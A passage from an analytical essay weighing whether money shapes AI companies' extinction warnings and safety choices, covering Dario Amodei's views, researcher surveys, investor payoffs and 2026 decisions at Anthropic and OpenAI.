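Alexander argues that AI companies' warnings of extinction are older than the companies, in reply to cynics who say the warnings are meant to make the companies' products sound powerful or to bring in rules that shut out competitors. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer and hoped that the competitors would cooperate.

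People with no commercial stake in AI share the concern. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. Alexander also argues that people who work at AI companies are no more likely to warn of the danger than those who have left or never worked at one.

This is convincing evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about his belief that Anthropic makes the world safer by building the technology itself. Money is more likely to influence that belief, because it gives the company a reason to continue and allows its founders to become extremely rich, whereas believing in the danger gives an AI company a reason to stop.

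Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, whatever their makers intend. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. When Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Any rule that keeps competitors in their current order benefits the leader. But this can't fully explain the essay's reception, since some of Anthropic's rivals supported it too.

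Amodei has also acknowledged that money has influence. In January 2026, he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz. In June, Anthropic warned that without global coordination, companies would have to make difficult safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*).

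One test of money's influence is whether people become less cautious as their shares gain value. In 2023 Amodei thought slowing down made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, although his stake had grown enormously. This counts against the idea that wealth made him complacent, but he still rejects a halt, the option that would cost Anthropic the most.

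Some employees doubt that their companies will put safety first. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so hurt the company. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Kokotajlo, who has given talks to current employees, says that staff keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

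### Grading the explanation

The payoffs best explain why investors give so little weight to extinction, since no investment can protect them from it. This is equally true for shareholders in Google and in a start-up, so limited liability and the inability to hedge against extinction explain more than venture finance does. Investors may also think extinction very unlikely. We could learn more by checking whether investors reward a developer for preventing disasters that would kill thousands of people but leave financial markets working.

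Payoffs explain less about which companies get money, but still a good deal. A developer that promised to stay small could not raise the sums that frontier models require. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the labs will have to earn a profit on that investment. But donors paid for OpenAI's early research, Anthropic began without venture funds, and much of the later money came from technology companies. Investors' search for a few huge winners helps explain how the industry became so large, but not why these labs exist.

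Ordinary profit and fear of rivals explain the labs' speed better than convex payoffs do. The leading labs weakened their promises to pause whether or not they belonged to diversified companies, and Anthropic wants the law to impose a much longer wait than it will accept if it has to wait alone. None of the cases from 2026 shows that options, debts or computing commitments changed how fast a lab moved.

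The payoffs are weakest at explaining specific safety decisions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results while it was short of money, and Anthropic delayed training after raising a large sum. Neither decision looks like a gamble by people who keep the gains and escape the losses. Commercial motives are easier to see in which dangers the labs responded to, since both acted after failures that customers, regulators and investors could understand. But a developer that cared mainly about its own value would give visible failures the same priority even if its payoff were linear.
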